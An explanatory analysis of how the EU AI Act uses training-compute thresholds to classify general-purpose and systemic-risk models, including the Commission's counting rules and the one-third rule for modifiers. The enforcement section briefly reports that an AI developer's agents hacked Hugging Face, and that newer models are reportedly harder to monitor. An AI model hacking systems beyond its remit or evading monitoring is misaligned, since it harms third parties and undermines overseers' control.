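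The Commission must reject insufficient arguments against classification, and the extra duties apply while it considers the case. The provider cannot rely on its safety measures, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, because reducing risk is one of the duties that follow from classification. If such measures were enough to avoid classification, the provider would also avoid the evaluations that test whether they work.

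Suppose a company trains a model with 1.5 × 10^25 operations in late 2026, about 3% of the estimated total for Grok 4, and the model scores well below the leading models on every major benchmark. Under the Commission's reading of Article 52, those scores are a good argument against classifying the model as one with systemic risk, because they suggest that it lacks high-impact capabilities. If the model scored close to the leaders, the company would have a poor case, however carefully it had restricted the model.

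### Designating a model below the threshold

When the Commission designates a model, it has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, for example text, images or biological sequences
- benchmark results, including the model's adaptability, autonomy and access to tools
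- reach in the EU market, which the annex presumes at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users

The November draft's test of business users thus survives in a weaker form. Under that draft, having 10,000 business users would have been enough to put a model in the class. Now that number establishes only that the model has a large reach, which the Commission must weigh with the other criteria.

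DeepSeek-V3 shows why the Act needs this route, since its pre-training took only a third as many operations as the threshold. If the Commission considered such a model equivalent to the most advanced ones, it could still designate it. But the Commission would have to assemble the evidence itself and probably defend the decision against a provider that knows the model much better. This takes more time and resources than relying on a presumption, so designation suits an occasional exception better than a large group of efficient models.

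### How many models the threshold catches

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite estimates that about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and two exceeded 10^26. Hacker had counted no more than about four above 10^25 sixteen months earlier. The paper then forecasts the numbers for the end of 2028:

| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | 90% interval |
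|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The forecast starts from the total amount of computing available for AI and works down to individual models. Kumar and Manning first estimate how fast that total grows. The compute used to train the models in Epoch AI's database grew 6.3-fold a year between 2017 and 2023, while a separate analysis of chip supply and investment suggests 3.4-fold growth in the years ahead. They give the second figure three times as much weight, which they admit is a subjective choice:

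(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) ÷ 4 ≈ 4.1-fold growth a year

They then assume that developers spend 40% of this compute training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and running finished models.

The last step divides the training compute among models of different sizes. In the historical data, models ten times as large together received roughly ten times as much compute. Most of each year's compute therefore went into models close in size to the largest one. In 2023 the largest was Gemini Ultra, and about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, or 90% of the year's total, went into models between 5 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If these models had averaged 2 × 10^25 FLOP, there would have been six. Kumar and Manning repeat this calculation many times with different assumptions, including varying the largest model's share of a year's training compute from 5% to 50%.

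The number of new models above a fixed threshold rises faster each year, because the largest training runs exceed the threshold by a growing margin. This result is more reliable than the exact medians. The forecast relies on patterns up to 2023, before developers began to use large amounts of compute for reasoning models. It also uses a database of notable models that misses some obscure ones, so if the assumptions about growth hold, the medians are more likely to be too low than too high.

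The number of models the AI Office has to supervise could be lower, because some models are available only in China and it is unclear whether image and video generators count as general-purpose. It could also be higher, because companies that modify an existing model may acquire duties of their own. The number also depends on what is treated as a single model. Erben and colleagues point out that developers now update their models so often that it is hard to tell a new model from a new version of an old one.

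More recent evidence is less precise but consistent with the direction of the forecast. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months.

### The case for raising it

The 10^25 threshold covered about 30 models in April 2025, which was already too many by Erben and colleagues' standard of 10 to 20. A threshold of 10^26 would have covered only two. Training runs have grown since, and 10^26 is now the obvious candidate for a higher threshold. It is a fifth of Grok 4's estimated training compute, and adopting it would bring the EU into line with California and New York.

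The AI Office's capacity is another reason to raise the threshold. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is enough, in principle, to assign one person to each of 30 models, but with Kumar and Manning's median of 165, each person would have four or five models, many of them old and no longer near the best.

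Raising the threshold once would not solve the problem for long. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 81 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, several times the number Erben and colleagues want covered. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend regular reviews, with continuous assessment by regulators and expert groups. They also warn that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier, and that they drew general lessons from limited data because few companies disclose how they train reasoning models.

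### The case for keeping or lowering it

The main argument for a lower threshold is that algorithms keep improving. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year. A developer who needed 2 × 10^25 operations to match GPT-4 in 2023 would need about 7 × 10^23 three years later. If a GPT-4-level model was risky enough to regulate in 2023, it is hard to see why an equally capable one should be exempt because its developer was more efficient.

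A regulator who accepted this argument would have to keep lowering the threshold. In the example, even Hacker's proposed 10^24 would be too high after three years. The threshold would soon cover universities and small companies, which it was meant to spare, and hundreds of models with no unusual abilities. By then, society may also have adapted to a 2023 level of capability. Erben and colleagues reject the approach because a fixed level of capability becomes harder to track through compute as algorithms improve.

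Article 51(3) doesn't fully settle whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold. It requires the Commission to amend the threshold in light of developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower it if the aim is to catch a particular level of ability, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it because larger training runs become affordable. But the article also says that the threshold should reflect the state of the art, and the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models. Both provisions favour a higher threshold, so lowering it would be harder to justify under the current text than raising it.

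Keeping the threshold at 10^25 has advantages that both sides tend to underrate. Companies can plan around a fixed number, and a provider whose model is clearly behind the most advanced ones can try to rebut the presumption. If The Future Society's cost estimate is roughly right, including a few models unnecessarily does much less harm than missing a dangerous one. However, that estimate is a share of total investment. As chip time gets cheaper, the same compliance work will take up a larger share, and the companies that newly reach 10^25 will be the ones least able to afford it.

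### Indexing it to the largest run

Kumar and Manning also examine a threshold that automatically adjusts to a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would cover a roughly steady number of new models each year from 2025 to 2028, with a median of 14 to 16 and a 90% interval of 6 to 35. The median is close to the number Erben and colleagues recommend.

With Grok 4 as the largest known run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If another company then trained a model with 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 2.5 × 10^26, and every model between the old and new thresholds would leave the class even though it was no safer than before. Developers also couldn't calculate whether their own models were in the class, because the threshold would depend on a competitor's training run that might be secret. The Commission could avoid some of these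 problems by collecting compute figures confidentially and publishing a new threshold once a year.

The Commission would probably change the threshold by delegated act, a type of secondary legislation that either Parliament or the Council can block within a set period. The Spanish presidency had wanted implementing acts instead, because these give member states more influence while the Commission is drafting. It is uncertain whether a delegated act could replace the number with a formula, since Article 51(3) refers only to amending thresholds.

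The Commission has so far kept the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly addressed delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. They postponed rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the threshold. Bertuzzi sees the Commission's decision on whether to update it as an early test of how the Act balances adaptability with legal predictability. CERRE (2025), a Brussels regulation think tank, doubts that any compute figure will remain a good proxy for risk for long.

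### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). According to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, the AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with model testing.

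The first formal requests for information followed on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described them in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name the recipients, but said that they included some developers of the most advanced models. Others received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. The questions covered:

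- cybersecurity and the physical protection of models, including against theft by people or by AI
- how much access developers give to outside evaluators
- what developers do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, which apply to general-purpose models whether or not they pose systemic risk. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then a fine. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which covers evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security.

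It is not publicly known which providers have notified the Commission that they crossed the threshold. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, with allowances for trade secrets, but no list seems to have appeared by early December 2026. One indirect sign is a Euractiv report that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act after its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Among model providers, only those with systemic-risk models have to report serious incidents, so OpenAI presumably accepts that at least one of its models counts as one.

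In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents, Uuk reports. It asked how many had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, and also about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. None of the questions made public so far concerns the amount of compute a company used. Both companies train models far above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. For a smaller developer with a model at 9 × 10^24 or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, whether the model crosses the threshold may depend on which operations the developer counts.

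## The Commission's 2025 guidelines on what to count

The AI Act's only guidance on which operations to count is recital 111, which gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 turns this into rules that providers can apply. The general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission added examples of what to include and what to leave out, but didn't attempt a complete list because training methods change quickly.

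The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a provider that counts differently takes a risk. The Commission has said it will revise them as technology and practice change. Its download page still has the version of 18 July 2025.

### Work that counts

Providers must count every operation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, including the forward and backward passes of pre-training, fine-tuning and any later training. If a provider starts from the parameters of an existing model, the compute used to train those parameters counts too.

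Providers must also count the forward passes that generate synthetic data, unless the data is publicly accessible. These passes don't change any parameters, but the model learns from the data they produce. The rule includes discarded samples. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed them to find the 10.

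The rule depends on whether the synthetic data is public, not on who generated it. A provider that buys private synthetic data from another company should therefore count the operations used to generate it. If the seller doesn't disclose how large its model is or how many samples it rejected, the provider would have to estimate them.

The count covers the model's whole life, which the Commission says begins with the large pre-training run. If the provider changes the model later, before or after release, it is still the same model. Suppose a model has used 9.0 × 10^24 operations at release and each later update takes another 4 × 10^23. The third update brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25, which puts the model over the threshold months after its launch.

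This broad idea of a model stops providers from resetting the count by renaming an update, but the annex has no rule for separate branches of the same model. A provider might, for example, fine-tune three specialised versions of one base model separately. If the base took 9.0 × 10^24 operations and each version another 5 × 10^23, each version totals 9.5 × 10^24, while the base and all three versions together total 1.05 × 10^25. Counting each version separately makes more sense, since none of them benefits from the fine-tuning of the others.

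### Work that providers can leave out

The annex lists six exclusions. The Commission explains the first three in the list, but readers have to infer the reasons for the others.

The guidelines exclude public synthetic data because a provider may be unable to tell it from other public text. Anyone who collects text from the internet now collects some that models wrote. Even for a known dataset, it could be impossible to count the compute used to generate it. Erben and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers from 17 models, many of them from companies that don't disclose their compute.

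The exclusion also seems to cover data that a provider generated and then published. The Commission's reason doesn't apply to such data, because the provider knows which text its own model generated. A provider just above 10^25 FLOP could therefore try to get below the threshold by publishing its synthetic data. Competitors could then train on that data for free, which would deter many companies from doing this.

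The guidelines exclude evaluations and red-teaming because they measure a model without improving it. Counting them would also give providers near the threshold a reason to test less. But the exclusion covers only "purely diagnostic" work. If a provider collects a model's answers during red-teaming and later fine-tunes on them, the operations that produced those answers should count, because the answers have become training data.

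The guidelines exclude exploratory research if it improves the model only through what people learn from it. For example, a company might train hundreds of small models to find a better learning method, without using any of their parameters in the product. Erben and colleagues recommended the same exclusion, comparing such experiments to the earlier published research that every developer builds on. The rule also settles how to treat an abandoned run, which the US order left open. If the company starts again from scratch, the failed run contributed only lessons, so it doesn't count.

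The same exclusion covers failed experiments in synthetic data generation. A provider that generates two trillion tokens and rejects all of them counts none of the compute used to generate them, but if it keeps 1% of them for training, it counts the compute for all two trillion.

The fourth exclusion is the training of parent models in distillation, where a smaller student model learns from a larger model's outputs. One parent can be used to train many students, and adding its full training compute to each of them would put even tiny models above the threshold. The fifth is the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning. Training a reward model doesn't change the parameters of the model it helps to train. Erben and colleagues add a practical reason: nobody knows how to work out how much an auxiliary model's training contributes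 to the main model's abilities.

Both exclusions cover only the training of the parent or reward model. The general rule suggests that the forward passes used to run either model do count, since their outputs feed directly into the new model's training. Both exclusions also apply "whether or not" the parent or reward model is the same model as the one the provider is assessing. Read literally, this could let a provider whose model scores its own answers leave that model's training out of the total. The Commission is very unlikely to have meant this, because it would contradict the rule that parameter updates always count.

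The last exclusion is for recomputed activations. Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass, and the chip needs them again in the backward pass. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them a second time. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter and token to the usual six. A run of 9.0 × 10^24 operations would then take 1.2 × 10^25, although the finished model would be the same. Providers who estimate compute from chip-hours have to subtract the repeated work if their utilisation figure includes everything the chips did.

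### A model that crosses because of synthetic data

Suppose a company trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens. Half a trillion of those tokens are synthetic text from an older in-house model with 200 billion parameters, which the company has not published. The company kept one sample in eight, so the older model generated four trillion tokens in total. Generating text requires only forward passes, which take two operations per parameter per token.

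| Work | Calculation | FLOP | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 100 billion × 14 trillion | 8.4 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × 100 billion × 0.5 trillion | 0.3 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Synthetic text, kept | 2 × 200 billion × 0.5 trillion | 0.2 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Synthetic text, discarded | 2 × 200 billion × 3.5 trillion | 1.4 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Small experiments before the large run | Assumed | 1.5 × 10^24 | No |
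| Evaluations and red-teaming | Assumed | 0.1 × 10^24 | No |

The rows that count add up to 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. Without the synthetic data, the total would be 8.7 × 10^24. Including only the samples that the company kept would raise it to 8.9 × 10^24, so the total exceeds the threshold only because the discarded samples also count. A company with a better generator that kept half its samples would have needed to generate only one trillion tokens, using 0.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Its total would be 9.1 × 10^24 for a model of the same size, trained on the same amount of text.

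In this respect the rule measures the provider's effort more than the model's ability. Still, the Commission had little choice about including synthetic data, since recital 111 mentions it. The Commission could have counted only the compute used to generate the samples that a provider keeps, but synthetic data is often useful because it has been strictly filtered, and strict filtering requires generating many samples that are then discarded.

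### Two earlier approaches

In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum published guidance on measuring training compute. Erben and colleagues describe it as a consensus among several leading developers and based their own proposal on it. They found that it needed additions to cover "cumulative" compute in the Act's sense and to keep up with new training methods. They also disagreed with it on some practical matters, such as fixed reporting timelines.

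A proposal for the Joint Research Centre has three rules. The first is to count by default any computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the final model. In doubtful cases, a computation counts if it updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

They tried this on Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI. Part of its post-training used pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Several models wrote the answers and another model graded them. A frozen copy of Tülu, taken before this stage, then calculated how likely it would have been to give each answer, and the training program used those probabilities to adjust the model. The answers and grades could help to train any other model, so Erben and colleagues leave them out. The probabilities are useful only for Tülu, so they count, along with the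 training passes:

(6 + 2) × 150 million tokens × 405 billion parameters ≈ 4.9 × 10^20 FLOP

The 6 is for training and the 2 for the frozen copy's forward pass. The result is tiny compared with the roughly 4 × 10^25 operations used to train the original model, yet the model's average score across a set of tests rose from 58.2 to 61.2. Under the Commission's annex, the company would also have to count the compute used to generate the answers, unless the answers were public.

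This is the main difference between the two approaches. Erben and colleagues would have left out the compute used to generate all reusable synthetic data, so the hypothetical model in the table above would have stayed at 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP. They argue that such data resembles a dataset written by people, whose production nobody counts, and that an auditor cannot easily tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text or which model generated it. They also object that the same training example can take very different amounts of compute to produce, depending on how many others the developer rejected. They wanted companies that generate data and companies that buy it to be treated the same.

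The Commission's rules deal with the last two objections reasonably well. Providers count all samples, however many they reject, and they count bought data if it is private. The auditing problem remains, because a provider's records are likely to be the only evidence of how much text it generated and threw away, and a provider near the threshold has an obvious reason to keep poor records. Erben and colleagues acknowledged that the Act's wording went against their position on synthetic data.

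Their second rule is to average the architecture-based and hardware-based estimates, whereas the Commission lets providers choose one method. Suppose the architecture-based estimate is 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP and the hardware-based estimate is 1.2 × 10^25. Their geometric mean is 9.8 × 10^24, just under the 10^25 threshold. Under the guidelines, the provider has to decide which estimate it believes, and a regulator who sees only that one may never learn of the other.

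The third rule lets providers skip detailed tracking of minor items that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. Erben and colleagues chose 20% because the two estimation methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, which puts each about 18% away from their geometric mean. They saw little point in tracking items smaller than the measurement error. But unlike a measurement error, an omission always lowers the total. A provider that tracked 9.9 × 10^24 operations and left out just under 20% of its total could have used almost 1.24 × 10^25.

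The Commission's guidelines contain no such exemption, but their 30% error margin may have a similar effect. A provider that leaves out a fifth of the true total is still within the margin if the rest of its estimate is nearly exact.

### When to estimate and what to report

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider must estimate a model's cumulative training compute, including later work such as fine-tuning, before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission. The reason given in recital 112 of the Act is that companies allocate chips to large runs in advance.

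Erben and colleagues, who had limited information about how companies work, suggested that developers can usually be sure of this one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins. Elsewhere in the report, they put the decision on compute at three to four weeks before. Either way, the Commission could receive the notice before there is a model to test. They therefore proposed that companies give notice three times: when they commit the chips, after training, and when the model is final.

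If the first estimate is below the threshold, the provider has to keep monitoring. The invented company might have planned to keep one synthetic sample in four, and so expected to generate two trillion tokens and use 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in total. It would have had no reason to notify anyone. If poor quality then forced it to generate twice as much text, the expected total would have risen to 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. The two weeks for notification would have started when the company knew this, not when training ended.

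The notification must give the estimate in FLOP to two significant figures, as in 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations. Providers submit the notification through EU SEND, a platform for confidential documents, according to the European Commission's page on the guidelines. After rounding, the invented company would report 1.0 × 10^25, even though its model is in the class only because its compute is greater than 10^25.

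Erben and colleagues wanted notifications to include more information, such as the number and type of chips, the length of the run, the expected utilisation and the basic design of the model. With these, the Commission could repeat the calculation. A description of the method allows that only if the provider includes enough detail.

Providers that were already training a model above the threshold when the duties began to apply, on 2 August 2025, had two weeks from that date to notify the Commission. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the provider. The extra duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, even if this is discovered later.

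### What a 30% margin allows

Providers may use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The Commission allows this because precise figures are hard to get, especially before training ends. It expects providers to document their assumptions and the uncertainty.

For a reported 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the margin is 2.4 × 10^24 either way:

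- lowest true value: 8.0 × 10^24 × 0.7 = 5.6 × 10^24
- highest true value: 8.0 × 10^24 × 1.3 = 1.04 × 10^25

A provider can thus follow the guidelines and report an estimate as low as about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that is actually above the 10^25 threshold. A model with an estimate of up to about 1.43 × 10^25 might also actually be below it.

The margin doesn't raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25, because Article 51 refers to the compute that a provider actually used, and non-binding guidelines can't change that. If the 8.0 × 10^24 model turned out to have used 1.04 × 10^25 operations, the provider's estimate would have been acceptable, but the model would have been in the systemic-risk class all along. The honest error would probably count in the provider's favour if the Commission considered a fine. The estimate must also reflect the provider's "best judgement", so a provider that has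 good reason to believe the true figure is 1.0 × 10^25 can't report 8.0 × 10^24 just because the difference fits within the margin.

The annex counts operations in all number formats equally. Erben and colleagues explain that this is because a model trained in 32-bit numbers is only marginally better than one trained with the same number of operations in 16-bit numbers.

A footnote in the annex could lead providers that train mainly on very long texts to underestimate their compute by far more than the margin allows. The annex allows the simple formula of six operations per parameter and token for "large" dense language models, because attention adds negligible compute for them. It defines a model as large if it has many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. For a context of 131,072 tokens, that is about 10,900 parameters, and every modern language model has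 far more. The comparison works only if it uses the model's width (how many numbers represent each token) instead of its parameter count. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, not much more than 10,900, and at that context length attention adds about 67% to the formula's result.

### The lower line at 10^23

The Commission found it impossible to list the tasks that a general-purpose model must be able to perform, so it uses training compute and type of output as a first indication. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video.

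The Commission bases the condition about outputs on its view that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason more than any other kind of output does. Image and video generators have a narrower range, but it includes them because they can produce many kinds of visual content.

This test counts fewer kinds of operations than the 10^25 threshold does. It includes only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, so it excludes synthetic data generation. A small developer that uses 8 × 10^22 operations for training and 5 × 10^22 for generating training text counts only the 8 × 10^22 and stays below this test's threshold. The Commission wanted a test that small companies could apply easily, and parameter updates are the easiest part to count.

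The Commission's April 2025 consultation draft set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft with the final text. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* adds that the condition about outputs was new in the final version. The Commission explains the higher number in a footnote. Several of its original example models took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, but universities and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research, and the Commission decided that they didn't represent the models the Act should cover.

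The change makes a large difference to small developers. At Clark's 2024 prices for chip time, 10^22 operations cost about $6,900 and 10^23 about $69,000. A one-billion-parameter model reaches 10^22 after about 1.7 trillion training tokens and 10^23 after about 17 trillion.

A model can be above the compute threshold and still not be general-purpose if it does only a narrow set of tasks. The European Commission gives several examples, each trained with 10^24 FLOP. A model that only transcribes speech meets the test because it produces text, but it isn't general-purpose because its task is too narrow. The same goes for models that only read text aloud, sharpen images, fill in damaged parts of pictures or turn lyrics into songs. A chess program or a weather model doesn't meet the test, because it doesn't generate language, or images or video from text.

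A model below 10^23 FLOP is also general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks well. More small models will qualify as training methods improve. The Commission has said it may in future use benchmarks to decide which models are general-purpose.

This first test also affects the higher threshold, because only a general-purpose model can be a systemic-risk model. The provider of a chess program trained with 10^26 FLOP would therefore have no duties under this part of the Act.

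### The eight reference models

The Commission started from recital 98 of the Act, which treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general-purpose. It based the threshold on the compute typically needed to train such models, which it estimated from eight widely used models labeled only A to H.

| Model | Parameters | Training | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
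| A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| B (images) | 1 billion | 200,000 hours on A100 chips | 10^23 |
| C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| D | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| E | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| F | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| G | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion tokens, with repeats | 1.5 × 10^23 |
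| H | 1 billion | 370,000 hours on H100 chips | 6.5 × 10^23 |

The operation count and the recital give different results for two of the models. Model A has almost four billion parameters but falls below the threshold because its developer trained it on relatively little text. Model C has only 600 million parameters but is above the threshold because it was trained on eleven times as much text. Compute takes both size and data into account, which the Commission sees as its advantage over a parameter count. But this also makes the threshold a poor match for the recital, which starts from a billion parameters.

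The Commission's inputs give 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP for Model B, just above the 10^23 threshold, assuming that the chips reached 50% of their peak speed. Below about 46%, the model would fall under the threshold. The 50% is a guess, near the upper end of the typical range of 20% to 60% for language models.

The same guess matters much more for Model H, which appears to be Llama 3.2 1B. For its chip-hours to match the 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP that the architecture formula gives for that model, the chips would have had to run at about 4% of their peak speed throughout:

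(5.4 × 10^22) ÷ (370,000 × 3,600 × 989 trillion) ≈ 0.04

Poor utilisation alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Even at 20% utilisation, the bottom of the typical range, those hours would amount to 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, almost five times the formula's result. The 370,000 hours more likely include running the larger Llama models that Meta trained this one to imitate.

If so, the estimate for Model H is wrong under the Commission's own rules. Running a larger model to produce examples or target probabilities doesn't directly update the small model's parameters, and the test for general-purpose models counts only compute that does. Model H would fall below 10^23 FLOP, like Model A. Settling this would require information from Meta on what the chip-hours include.

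The 10^23 FLOP threshold doesn't depend on Model H, because the more reliable architecture formula puts all five models from C to G above it. But only D and E of those five have between one and two billion parameters, so there is little evidence that 10^23 FLOP is typical for a one-billion-parameter model, and the true figure for Model H may be evidence against it. For a developer with a similar small model, the choice of method could decide whether the Act's documentation and copyright duties appear to apply.

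## Fine-tuned, distilled and merged models

Most companies that build on AI models further train a model that someone else has trained, or combine several models into one, instead of carrying out a large pre-training run. According to Recital 97 of the AI Act, such work can produce new models, but the Act doesn't specify how much modification is needed. If any amount were enough, a student who briefly fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B could become the provider of a systemic-risk model, because the 3.8 × 10^25 operations Meta used to train it would count towards the new model's total.

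### The one-third rule

A downstream modifier is a person or firm, other than the original provider, that changes a general-purpose AI model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion for a significant change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The idea of treating a modifier as a provider comes from EU product law, which can treat a product as new after an important overhaul.

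A third of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. An outsider could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify the model, which is more than the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, without meeting the one-third criterion.

The Commission chose a relative figure because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. With the formula of six operations per parameter and token, the number of parameters cancels out:

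(6 × parameters × new tokens) ÷ (6 × parameters × original tokens) = new tokens ÷ original tokens

For ordinary fine-tuning, the modifier therefore crosses the rule's threshold if it trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is 5 trillion, whether the model has 10 billion parameters or 100 billion.

The European Commission's draft of April 2025, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*, had proposed fixed thresholds instead. The threshold for the duties that apply to all general-purpose models was about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. A model with one billion parameters reaches that after 500 billion tokens of fine-tuning, but a model of Llama's size reaches it after only 1.2 billion, so the fixed threshold would have most affected people who modify large models.

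A modifier who uses more than one third of the original model's training compute has limited duties if the original is an ordinary general-purpose model. The technical documentation has to cover only the modification, and the copyright policy and training summary only the added data. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the law presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the modifier has to notify the Commission and take on the full set of systemic-risk duties. The Commission's reason is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that the original provider and the modifier may both have to comply.

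The rule never applies to the original provider's own changes, which Orrick lists as a difference from the draft. Work that a contractor does on the provider's behalf also remains part of the provider's model. When customers fine-tune a model through the developer's online service and never hold its weights, the guidelines suggest that control over the weights may determine who counts as the modifier, which would usually be the developer.

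Sources differ on how firm the rule is. The guidelines call the one-third figure indicative and require a case-by-case assessment. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) describes it as a general presumption. The European Commission's questions and answers are more categorical, stating that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third. Under that wording, a modifier whose fine-tuning uses little compute but has large effects would not become a provider, but it might under the guidelines.

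### If the original's compute is unknown

A modifier who can't be expected to know the original's training compute, and can't estimate it, compares the modification with a third of a legal threshold instead:

- if the original is a systemic-risk model: 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- if it is any other general-purpose model: 10^23 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP

These fallbacks can be far lower than the ordinary limit. Suppose the original model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, about the estimate for Grok 4. A modifier who knows this figure can use up to 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, while one who doesn't can use only 3.3 × 10^24, a fiftieth as much, even though the model and its risks are the same. At Clark's 2024 prices for chip time, the two limits are about $115 million and $2.3 million.

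The difference can be even larger for models outside the systemic-risk class. For an original trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the limit is 3 × 10^24 if the modifier knows that figure and 3.3 × 10^22 if not, which is about ninety times lower. In rare cases, the limit is higher for a modifier who doesn't know the figure. If the Commission designated DeepSeek-V3 as a systemic-risk model, a third of its pre-training compute would be only 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and the fallback limit used when the figure is unknown would be three times as high.

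The fallbacks treat an unknown original as if it were at the bottom of its legal class. That is cautious, but it gives the modifier a lower limit because the original developer keeps its compute secret. Modifiers therefore have good reason to estimate the figure, and even a rough estimate would raise the limit a lot. If an outsider estimates the original at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and could be wrong by a factor of three, the true figure is at least 1.7 × 10^26. A third of that is 5.6 × 10^25, still 17 times the fallback. The guidelines refer modifiers to the annex for estimation methods, but few outsiders could estimate a secretive developer's compute to the 30% accuracy the annex requires. It is unclear whether a rougher estimate would be enough.

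This problem arises mainly when a company releases or licenses a model's weights without disclosing how much data the model was trained on. It is less common than it might seem, because the developers of most of the largest models do not share the weights.

### What real modifications use

Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below these limits. Erben and colleagues calculated that the preference tuning of AllenAI's Tülu 405B, which started from Llama 3.1 405B, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. The one-third limit for Llama is about 26,000 times that, and the fallback for systemic-risk models is almost 7,000 times that. Preference tuning was only one stage of AllenAI's work, but the other stages would have needed thousands of times as much compute to reach either limit. Meta's own fine-tuning of Llama took roughly 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/36 of Llama's one-third limit.

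A modification can improve a model substantially while using little compute. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose accuracy on a standard mathematical reasoning test rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data. The fine-tuning took about 2% of the original training compute, far below the one-third threshold. It is debatable whether this is a "significant change" in capabilities, since small models improved in this way still seem less flexible across subjects than larger ones.

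When the Commission published the guidelines in July 2025, it expected few modifications to exceed the one-third threshold. A clear example appeared in March 2026, when Cursor, the American company behind an AI code editor, released a programming model called Composer 2. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Cursor first continued pre-training on a large dataset of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks.

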